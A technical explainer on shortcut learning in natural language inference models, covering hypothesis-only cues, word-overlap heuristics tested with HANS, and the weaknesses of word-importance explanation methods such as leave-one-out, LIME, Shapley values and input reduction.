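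To test whether full models use the cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The decomposable attention model, the one in the running example, was 92.4% accurate on the easy SNLI pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap suggests this, but pairs without an obvious cue may also be harder to judge for someone who reads both texts. The researchers also note that a cue doesn't make an example wrong, since a hypothesis with "nobody" may really contradict its premise.

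### Blanking the premise

The hypothesis-only test can also check a single prediction. A developer blanks the premise and runs the model again on the hypothesis alone. This is a sufficiency test with the whole hypothesis as the highlight. In the earlier invented example, blanking the premise lowered the probability of contradiction from 0.92 to 0.60, so the model would still predict contradiction. The probability was 0.33 with both texts blank, so the model doesn't favour that label by default.

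If the prediction stays the same when the premise is blanked out, the hypothesis is enough to produce the label with this kind of blank. The model may still have used the premise when it had one. As in the OR model, a cue in the hypothesis and the clash between the instruments could each be enough on its own.

It also does not prove that the model learned a quirk of the annotators. In one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, many hypotheses state that someone or something was sentient. Their encoder correctly accepted that "experts" were sentient and rejected that "the campaign" was, which requires knowledge of the world but no premise. The encoder reached 86.6% on that dataset, above the best published result for models that read both texts (80.6%).

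The prediction may also stay unchanged because the model gives most damaged inputs the same label. Blanking the premises of many pairs and counting the predicted labels would test this. If the model predicts "contradiction" for nearly all of them, we can learn little about this hypothesis from an unchanged "contradiction" prediction.

A prediction that changes is also hard to interpret. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MNLI pairs, and BERT's accuracy fell to 35.5%, about what it would get by always predicting the most common label. BERT may have needed the premise, but a model that gave every incomplete pair the same label could also get this score. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced the real premise with an uninformative one. RoBERTa was then 23.3 points more accurate on easy SNLI hypotheses than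 on hard ones, so it was still using cues in the hypothesis. The two experiments used different datasets, but they give developers good reason to try more than one way of blanking out text.

A more telling check is to write a new premise that reverses the correct label. For example, "a man sitting on the floor playing a banjo" plainly entails the hypothesis "a man playing banjo on the floor". If the model still predicts contradiction, something in the hypothesis is outweighing the premise.

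### Word overlap and the HANS test set

Blanking the premise can't reveal a shortcut that depends on both texts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to test for three of these. In each case, the model assumes that the premise entails a certain kind of hypothesis:

- **Lexical overlap:** any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. "The actor was paid by the judge" would entail "The actor paid the judge".
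- **Subsequence:** any unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** any complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

These rules work well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A model could handle those 133 with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

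HANS has 30 sentence templates, ten for each shortcut. Five of the ten produce pairs in which the premise entails the hypothesis, and five produce pairs in which it doesn't. With 1,000 pairs per template, there are 30,000 in all. Nearly every noun can plausibly do anything to any other, so a model can't succeed by judging which hypothesis sounds more likely. McCoy and colleagues counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as the same answer, not entailed, which makes chance 50%. They trained four models on MNLI:

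| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models labeled almost every pair an entailment. The decomposable attention model was bound to do this on the overlap pairs because it ignores word order. BERT has access to word order, yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

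The training data seem to be mostly responsible. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, BERT reached 100% in every category. But when they left out the entailed passive sentences, BERT scored 0% on those, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the remaining passives, which were all non-entailed. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, with nearly equal accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so people's mistakes don't follow the same rules.

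### Why colours can't show overlap

Overlap is a relation between the two texts, so colouring single words can't show it, just as it can't show a genuine comparison. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 when every hypothesis word occurs in the premise and 0.4 otherwise. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Leave-one-out gives "judge", "paid" and "actor" in the premise 0.5 each, since deleting any of them leaves a hypothesis word unmatched. Every other word, including every word in the hypothesis, gets zero because deleting it leaves no hypothesis word unmatched.

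If "judge" and "actor" trade places in the premise, entailment is no longer the correct answer, but the model's output and the three coloured words stay the same. The coloured words look like reasonable evidence in both cases, and the colours don't show that the model only checked whether the words matched. The best hint of this is that "was" and "by", which determine who paid whom, are uncoloured.

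Shapley values make this even more confusing because they give the two matching copies of "actor" opposite signs. If we consider only these two copies, the probability is 0.9 with neither copy, 0.9 with the premise copy alone, 0.4 with the hypothesis copy alone, and 0.9 with both. The premise copy therefore gets ½(0) + ½(0.5) = 0.25, and the hypothesis copy gets ½(−0.5) + ½(0) = −0.25.

### How far recent models still use these shortcuts

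*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, trained on MNLI in the ordinary way, still has accuracies of only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three non-entailed parts of HANS. The first figure varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Of the training methods the paper compares for BERT, the one with the best overall result raised the three accuracies to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. Developers who still use BERT-sized cross-encoders should therefore expect this problem unless they have trained against it.

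Large language models do better, even without training on the task. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports overall HANS accuracies of 76.2% for Qwen3-235B, 73.7% for Gemma3-27B and 65.5% for Llama3.1-8B. In the same paper, GPT-5.1 predicted entailment for 40.7% of 3,000 MNLI pairs whose two texts were very similar. The pairs were split equally among the three labels, so the correct share was 33.3%, and the bias is real but fairly small.

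The same models did much worse when several cues pointed to the same label. On pairs with five cues for entailment, including overlap, a short hypothesis and words like "might", GPT-5.1 was 57.1% accurate and Claude Opus 4.7 was 63.4%, even with extended reasoning. With three cues, they reached 87.9% and 82.3%. Part of that drop may come from how Sun and colleagues label the pairs. In every neutral pair of the five-cue set, the premise gives a person's job and a name like "Alex", and the hypothesis calls the person "he". The label is neutral because the premise doesn't state the person's gender. Many people would read "he" as referring to Alex, and a model that did so would lose points without using a shortcut.

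For cues in the hypothesis, the most informative recent test is by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They removed all the nouns from NLI pairs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy a model kept:

R = 100 · (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Seven language models and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, all answering directly, kept 36–72% on MNLI. They kept 14–29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 pairs from each dataset.

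The models might have memorized MNLI from their training data. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some have hypotheses in the style of MNLI, and others avoid its best-known cues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. Removing function words, which carry many of the cues, reversed this advantage.

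This is strong evidence that language models can use the cues, but weaker evidence that the cues decide their answers on intact pairs, because once the nouns are gone, guessing "contradiction" from a "not" may be the best anyone could do.

Synthetic training data may still contain the cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained a hypothesis-only BERT on SNLI and found it more accurate on pairs written by GPT-4 (88%) than on SNLI (72%). Fine-tuning can also teach a language model less visible shortcuts. In MNLI's entailed pairs, the hypothesis tends to have a more common verb or other predicate than the premise. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that fine-tuned models did poorly on pairs that break this pattern.

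### Do models use the words people expect?

A developer might hope that a model with sensible-looking scores is less likely to use shortcuts. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, give some reason for doubt. They used ANLI, whose annotators explained in their own words why their label was correct and why they thought the model had got it wrong. Prasad and colleagues turned each explanation into word scores in three ways:

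- **Hard:** a word scores 1 if it appears in the explanation and is not a very common word such as "the", and 0 otherwise.
- **Soft:** a second model reads the pair together with the explanation, and integrated gradients on that model provide the scores.
- **Expert:** for 60 pairs, three of the authors marked the words they thought the annotator had considered important. A word's score is the share of them who marked it.

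They took the absolute values of the models' integrated-gradients scores, correlated them with the human scores, and subtracted the correlation obtained with a random explanation from another pair. The table shows the results for the 60 pairs, which every model got wrong. The LSTM and bag-of-words models are simpler networks built on BERT's word vectors.

| Model | Accuracy on ANLI | Hard | Soft | Expert |
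|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 48.0% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa base | 50.5% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| ELECTRA base | 52.3% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| BERT large | 49.2% | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa large | 55.4% | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA large | 58.1% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| LSTM | 40.0% | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Bag of words | 35.8% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

BERT base agreed best with people on all three measures, and each large model agreed less than its smaller version. Agreement had no reliable relation to accuracy. The expert scores correlated with accuracy on ANLI at 0.42, but the correlation fell to −0.04 without the bag-of-words model. None of the three measures correlated significantly with accuracy on HANS. A model whose important words look right to people may therefore be just as likely as any other to assume that word overlap means entailment.

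The human scores are rough, since the hard scores correlated with the expert ones at only 0.24. The experiment also covers only wrong predictions, while the model scores explain the correct label, which the model didn't choose. Because Prasad and colleagues ignore the sign of the model scores, a word that pushed the model towards the right answer counts the same as one that pushed it away.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

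If a shortcut comes from the training data, another way to find it is to ask which training examples led to a prediction. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, did this for BERT. An influence function estimates how the prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence(z) = ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

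Here L(x) is the model's loss for its predicted label on the test input x, and L(z) is its loss on the training example z. The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that removing z should make the model less confident.

The estimate is guaranteed only for a class of models simpler than BERT, so Han and colleagues checked it by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence lowered the average confidence of NLI predictions by 11.62%, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.13%.

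They then compared influence with gradient-times-input scores on 50 sentiment examples and 30 HANS pairs, one per template. They deleted one word from each test input and checked how many of the ten most influential training examples (the top 0.1% of 10,000) remained in the top ten.

| Deleted word | Sentiment: unchanged | NLI: unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
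| Most negative score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Deleting the word that most supports a prediction should change the list most. It did for sentiment, but in NLI, deleting the most negative word changed the list more. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods can explain the same NLI prediction very differently. The scores were still somewhat informative, because deleting the median word had much less effect than deleting the word at either extreme. The problem was their signs, which are unreliable when words work together, as the two copies of "actor" showed. With only 30 artificial pairs, though, the size of the gap between 33.0% and 46.0% is quite uncertain.

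One of those pairs has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted entailment. The training examples that most supported this prediction included "Because you're having fun" paired with itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". None of the examples shown turns a passive sentence into an active one, but they all pair texts with overlapping words, so the model may have been right without being able to handle the passive.

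Han and colleagues also turned the idea into a measure. For each test pair, they fitted a curve that predicts a training example's word overlap from its influence:

overlap ≈ a + b · influence + c · influence²

If the model relies on overlap, the most influential examples should have high overlap whether they support or oppose the prediction, which makes c positive. Influence is measured in standard deviations, so at c = 0.0033, the squared term adds about 8 percentage points of overlap for an example five standard deviations from the average.

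The average c was 0.00328 for HANS pairs that the model classified as entailment and 0.00330 for the rest, so overlap seems to have played a role even when the model did not predict entailment. The average was 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, so the model may use overlap less on natural text than the HANS results suggest. When Han and colleagues added "not" to the hypotheses of the entailed HANS pairs, c fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053 for overlap and rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027 for negation.

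The measure only works for shortcuts that someone has already thought of. It is also slow. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes per test input on their graphics card with 10,000 training examples. They warn that a feature shared by the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it. For the passive pair, a developer could swap "manager" and "secretary" in the premise and see whether the model still predicts entailment.

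## When the score is wrong: deletion, overconfidence and disagreement

A sound model can also produce a strange highlight if the scoring method incorrectly measures what the model depended on. Most methods remove a word or shrink its vector, and treat the change in output as the word's importance. In a sentence pair, removing a word can change which label is correct or leave a text unlike anything in the training data.

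### Deletions in an entailed pair

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) shows an entailed pair from e-SNLI, with the premise "Two men dressed in black practicing martial arts on a gym floor" and the hypothesis "Two men are doing martial arts". The table gives the correct label, not a model's output, after a word is deleted from the premise or the hypothesis.

| Word deleted | From the premise | From the hypothesis |
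|---|---|---|
| two | neutral: there could be five men | entailment: men are doing martial arts |
| men | neutral: the two could be women | entailment: two are doing martial arts |
| martial | neutral: the arts could be painting | entailment: two men are doing arts |

Deleting a word from the premise removes evidence, while deleting one from the hypothesis usually leaves a weaker claim that the premise still supports. A model that judged every edited pair correctly would therefore give high leave-one-out scores to words in the premise and scores near zero to words in the hypothesis, even though it has to compare both texts. A model that only checks word overlap would produce much the same pattern.

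Neutral pairs work the other way round. If the hypothesis were "two tall men are doing martial arts", deleting "tall" would change the label from neutral to entailment, but no deletion from the premise could establish that the men are tall. In a contradiction, weakening either text can remove the conflict.

This matches the e-SNLI annotators' rules about which text to mark for each label. Leave-one-out could therefore agree with human highlights partly because of how deletion works, not because it measures the model accurately.

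A fixed correction for this would not work, because some deletions strengthen the claim. Deleting "martial" from "No men are practicing martial arts" makes the claim stronger, and deleting "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Other deletions leave ungrammatical text, such as "a man playing an electric on stage". A common complaint is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this version of the complaint in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the output.

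Their own objection is that the random starting weights and the training settings largely determine the output on such inputs. Suppose a developer trains BERT to rate the sentiment of single words, then explains its ratings by replacing each word with a mask token. Every score now depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment data. Users would misread these scores because they expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data.

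To compare ways of removing words, Hase and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on film reviews, and removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the removed tokens with the mask token or hid them from the attention layers. On SNLI, the better of these two options beat the next best by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Filling the gaps with words that had a high probability under a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best option.

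They take higher accuracy as a sign that the input is more familiar to the model. This is doubtful for sentence pairs. Replacing "martial" with "fine" in the premise gives a natural sentence that no longer entails the hypothesis, so a model would be right to change its answer.

Hase and colleagues also propose a remedy: adding damaged copies of the training inputs, with their original labels, to every batch. This lowered accuracy on undamaged inputs by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points. But the original label is often wrong for a damaged pair, so the training may reward the model for guessing from whatever words remain, including the cues in the hypothesis.

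### Realistic replacements

Input marginalization, which Siwon Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to keep the text natural. It masks word i, asks BERT which words could fill the gap, and averages the classifier's output over the candidates:

f̄ᵢ = Σ_w p(w | the other words) · m(x with w in place of xᵢ)ⱼ

The word's score is the difference in log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), between the original output m(x)ⱼ and this average.

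Pham and colleagues compared this method with plain deletion, using BERT classifiers for e-SNLI, film reviews and reading comprehension. The table shows three of the e-SNLI results. The first two rows give the average output as the top-scoring words are removed.

| Test | BERT replacements | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Output as top words are deleted (lower is better) | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Output as BERT replaces top words (lower is better) | 0.282 | 0.333 |
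| F1 against words that all three annotators marked | 0.457 | 0.521 |

Each method did best on the test that removes words the same way it does. Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have this bias too. When they removed the top words from film reviews and retrained the classifier, the methods did not differ significantly in five of six comparisons, and plain deletion did better in the sixth. Overall, they found no evidence that realistic replacements improve single-word scores.

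One reason is that deleting a single word usually has little effect on accuracy. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell by an average of 4.9 points whether a word was deleted or replaced. The other reason is that BERT often puts the same word back. For a premise about people preparing hot air balloons, BERT restored "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The classifier's average output over BERT's replacements is then almost identical to its original output, so "hot" scores close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer.

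BERT restored the exact missing word in about 60% of e-SNLI cases. This may be especially common with sentence pairs, because a BERT that reads both sentences can copy the word missing from one from the other.

The results were different for LIME, which deletes about half the words at once and lowered e-SNLI accuracy by 25.7 points. On film reviews, filling the gaps with BERT's first choice of word made LIME's rankings slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, though no closer to human highlights. Realistic replacements seem worth trying when many words are missing, but this evidence comes from single texts rather than sentence pairs.

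### Input reduction

Leave-one-out deletes one word and puts it back. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, kept deleting. For an SNLI pair, their procedure leaves the premise alone and shortens the hypothesis:

1. Record the label that the model predicts for the full pair.
2. Score every remaining word of the hypothesis, using the gradient as a fast estimate of the effect of deletion.
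3. Remove the word with the lowest score.
4. If the label is still the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

They also ran a beam search to find the shortest possible hypothesis. This search follows several deletion orders at once and considers up to five of the lowest-scoring words at each step. The model was BIMPM, an LSTM network that matches the two texts against each other. The search left an average of 1.50 words in the hypothesis, and the model's confidence was only slightly lower than on the full hypotheses.

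In one pair, the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When the hypothesis was cut to "dancing", the model still predicted contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706. But the premise supports "dancing", so if the fragment means anything, the correct label is now entailment.

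Feng and colleagues then showed crowd workers either the original or the reduced versions of pairs the model had classified correctly. The last column of the table shows results after a change in training.

| Correct label | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Reduced, after the change in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
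| Contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The model's predictions were the same for both versions. The workers also compared each reduced hypothesis with one that had the same number of words removed at random, and preferred the reduced one only 42–51% of the time, depending on the label.

The change in training teaches the model to be unsure about fragments. It fine-tunes the model to maximise

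Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum covers ordinary training pairs x with correct labels y, and the second covers reduced pairs x̃. The entropy term H rewards the model for spreading its probability over the labels. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 85.7%, and the average reduced hypothesis grew from 1.50 to 2.20 words. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

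"Dancing" became "two man dancing", which does conflict with "man and woman". The overall improvement was modest. Human accuracy on entailment pairs was still no better than guessing among three labels, and accuracy on neutral pairs fell slightly.

### Why the heatmap shifts

Feng and colleagues also recalculated the leave-one-out scores after each deletion. In a reading-comprehension example, the question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?" and "advertisement" had the highest score. After they deleted "QuickBooks", which had the lowest score, "advertisement" became the least important word in the question.

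Interactions between words can cause such a shift even when each score is correct for its own input. The leave-one-out score of "banjo" is f(both) − f(guitar) while "guitar" is present, and f(banjo) − f(neither) after "guitar" is deleted. The difference between the two scores is the interaction term. In the earlier OR model, where either instrument is enough for a contradiction, both words score 0 when both are present. Deleting "guitar" raises the score of "banjo" to 0.6.

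The OR model also shows how input reduction can discard good evidence. The procedure would remove one instrument as unimportant and keep the other, so a reader of the result would not learn that the model had used both.

### A faulty model or a faulty explanation?

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model. Neural networks learn to give confident answers, and ordinary training does not teach them to lower their confidence on fragments. When a word that people need gets a low score, the score may correctly reflect how little the model uses that word.

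They also found that the fragments worked on other models. When they gave 150 of the reduced SNLI pairs to the decomposable attention model, it predicted the same label 81.3% of the time. Shared cues in the SNLI hypotheses might explain this, since a quirk of one network would not. Feng and colleagues, however, consider poor uncertainty estimates the main cause. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) uses a version of input reduction to look for such cues. It masks the words of an NLI input step by step until RoBERTa changes its prediction, and collects the last version before the change.

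The alternative is to blame the explanation. How the model handles a fragment may have little to do with how it handled the full pair. Hase and colleagues found support for this on SNLI, where they searched at random for small sets of words that would preserve the prediction. For normally trained models, the sets they found had an average sufficiency of −0.015, so the model was slightly more confident in its label with most of the words gone. For models trained on damaged inputs, the best sets had a sufficiency of 0.154. Some of the apparent power of a few words had therefore come from how normally trained models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

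Both readings can be true of the same pair. A model shouldn't be 70.6% confident that "dancing" contradicts a premise about dancing. But "two man" may have determined the original prediction, in which case "dancing" is a poor explanation of it.

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, question whether the behavior is a fault. They shortened the questions given to BERT and XLNet, another pretrained network, but didn't change the passage containing the answer. Questions from SQuAD, a standard dataset, shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens to between two and three. In 85% of cases, BERT was more confident with the short question than with the full one.

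The short questions also worked fairly well on models trained on other datasets, so a quirk of one dataset is a less likely cause. Training BERT to be unsure about them lowered its F1 on unfamiliar datasets by 2.7 points on average. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the fragments may contain useful signals that people can't interpret. But 40% of the reduced SQuAD questions were empty, so the model could often find its answer from the passage alone. An NLI premise doesn't contain the label the way a SQuAD passage contains the answer, so these results are only indirect evidence about "dancing".

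### Do recent models behave the same way?

Not every BERT model fails under input reduction. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction to a model that judges sentiment towards a particular aspect of a product or service, and found that most of the reduced inputs it discusses were meaningful.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the NLI experiment on the language models of 2025 and 2026. The closest test, *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), removed word classes from questions to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in the stricter versions kept only nouns and numbers. In the worst cases, accuracy fell to single digits. The models also tended to write longer answers to the shortened questions. With only function words such as articles and prepositions removed, GPT-5.4's answers grew by 18 tokens on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's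 by 13.

These models may still have the problem. Adeyemi and colleagues applied the same filter to every question, while input reduction searches for the particular words that preserve an answer. A model could fail on most fragments, yet each pair could still have a one-word fragment that preserves its answer. Adeyemi and colleagues also measured accuracy, not confidence, and none of their five benchmarks is an NLI task. As noted earlier, language models keep part of their NLI accuracy when all nouns are removed, which suggests that they still answer from badly damaged pairs.

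### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often produce different highlights for the same prediction. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured agreement between methods with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same words. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They explained 500 predictions from each of three training runs for both a BiLSTM, which reads the words in both directions, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

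The table shows three comparisons. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, while the other datasets contain sentence pairs. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP scores from gradients.

| Methods compared | Model | SST-2 | IMDb | MNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, integrated gradients | BiLSTM | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
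| Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | BiLSTM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP | BiLSTM | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

For the BiLSTM, agreement between methods was clearly lower on sentence pairs than on single texts. For DistilBERT, it was already low on single texts, so it could not fall much further on sentence pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.15 means that two methods rank about 57% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

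These figures can make the disagreement look worse than it does on screen, because τ also counts the order of unimportant words. In one film-review example, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", yet their average τ was only 0.01.

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) looked for a linguistic reason why explanation methods disagree. They applied six methods to a DistilBERT trained on e-SNLI and compared the four highest-scoring tokens from each. The plain gradient tended to select nouns, while gradient-times-input often selected determiners. When the plain gradient selected the noun in a phrase such as "the ships", gradient-times-input selected the determiner about half the time. For three of the gradient methods, about 10% of the top tokens were punctuation. Since nearly every text in the dataset ends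 with a full stop, Kamp and colleagues think this tendency comes from the methods, not the model.

This shows that a scoring method can cause an article to be coloured. It doesn't show whether this happened to "a" in the running example, where the scores came from other methods.

Kamp and colleagues suggest that methods may highlight different words in the same phrase. They measured agreement on a scale from 0.5, where two methods chose entirely different items, to 1.0, where they chose the same ones. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens, compared with a chance level of 0.54, and 0.69 for phrases, compared with 0.57. On this comparison, agreement appears clearly better for phrases.

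However, those chance levels are based on four highlighted tokens per pair, and some methods selected around seven. When Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's own scores, chance agreement rose to 0.56–0.60 for tokens and 0.64–0.69 for phrases. On average, the methods exceeded these levels by about 0.03 for both tokens and phrases, so most of the apparent gain from phrases may occur because phrases are easier to match by chance.

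In the same test, gradient-times-input and a version of integrated gradients without the usual multiplication by the input mostly agreed with other methods no more than with their own shuffled scores. Both did better than chance when Kamp and colleagues used a stricter cutoff for counting a word as highlighted.

### Do the methods have to agree?

One reply is that methods need not agree if they answer different questions. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value can give the same word different scores without either being wrong, as in the OR model. Neely and colleagues similarly argue that if two words together indicate a contradiction, there may be no fact about which is more important. They conclude that researchers should stop treating agreement with other methods as evidence that an explanation is valid.

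This reply doesn't cover every disagreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to approximate the same quantity, yet their τ on SNLI was only 0.09 for DistilBERT. Unless most words had nearly equal SHAP scores, at least one method must have approximated them poorly.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence too, since two methods that both delete words can share the same errors. Kamp and colleagues argue that a result is more credible when methods that work differently both produce it, which is reasonable if the methods are independent. Neely and colleagues instead recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit their intuition. People would then select plausible explanations and might reject one that correctly showed the model using a shortcut.

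### Baselines, sampling and retraining

The same method can also produce different scores when a developer changes a setting. Pham and colleagues ran leave-one-out on e-SNLI with different replacements for the removed word. When they deleted the top-scoring words, the average output was 0.280 if the scores came from using BERT's padding token and 0.374 if they came from using its token for unknown words. Lower is better, so the choice of replacement substantially affected the ranking. An interface should therefore state which replacement it used.

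Sampling adds random error. For LIME, suppose that each word is missing from half of n perturbed copies, all copies count equally, and the output varies with a standard deviation σ for reasons unrelated to the word in question. The slope for a word is roughly the difference between two averages over n/2 copies each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2)) = 2σ/√n.

Suppose "banjo" and "man" have true slopes of 0.37 and 0.34, and σ is 0.3 (all invented numbers). The standard error of the difference between the slopes is √2 times that of either slope. With 1,000 copies, it is about 0.027, and LIME would rank "man" above "banjo" in roughly one run out of eight. This would happen in more than a third of runs with 100 copies, and in fewer than one in a hundred with 5,000. Running LIME twice with different random seeds is a quick way to check whether the order of two words is reliable.

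Some of the disagreement in the Neely results may be this kind of noise. Grad-SHAP usually estimates the integral from a few randomly chosen points, while integrated gradients uses a regular series of points, and the τ between the two methods on SNLI was only 0.39 for DistilBERT.

Retraining has a different effect, because it produces a new model. When Longpre and colleagues retrained their question-answering model with new random seeds, the reduced questions overlapped by 57.1% on average, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions. That is well above chance, but much of each reduced question still depended on the training run. Kamp and colleagues trained ten models and chose the one whose scores varied least, so an ordinary model may be less stable than theirs.

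The best method can also change with the architecture. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested whether scores pick out the nouns that agree in number with the next verb. They compared integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On newspaper text, integrated gradients passed more often with an LSTM (82% against 78%), but SmoothGrad passed more often with a transformer (84% against 73%).

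Two training runs may give different word scores because the models rely on different words, even if their accuracy is the same. To check whether sampling noise explains the difference, a developer can first score each model several times with different sampling seeds. If "man" scores above "banjo" every time on one model and below it every time on the other, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The models may use the words differently, or they may only react differently to broken sentences.

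## Highlighting the differences between two texts

An interface can colour the differences between the two texts instead of scoring words for importance. A reader who sees "guitar" and "banjo" coloured will probably take them as the reason for a contradiction. But the colour could mark the words that differ, the differences that change the meaning, or the differences that affected the model's output.

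### Three kinds of difference

*Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) gives the pair "It was restored in the 1980s" and "It was destroyed in the eighties". To find out which difference lowers a model's similarity score, a developer can replace a word in the second sentence with its counterpart from the first and run the model again.

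| Difference | Do the words differ? | Does the meaning differ? | Similarity once the words match (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| restored / destroyed | yes | yes | 0.74 |
| 1980s / eighties | yes | no | 0.95 |

This model's score hardly changes when "restoring" becomes "destroying", but it depends heavily on how the decade is written. Highlighting the words that differ would colour both rows, highlighting differences in meaning would colour only the first, and highlighting what lowered the score would mainly colour the second.

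Programs that compare two versions of a file find differing words by matching strings. Their output can be misleading even as a list of edits. In an example from *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on text revision, string matching treats "went on to conduct" as a single deletion. A more useful analysis would show that the writer deleted "went on to" and replaced "conduct" with the near-synonym "performed".

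### Finding differences by alignment

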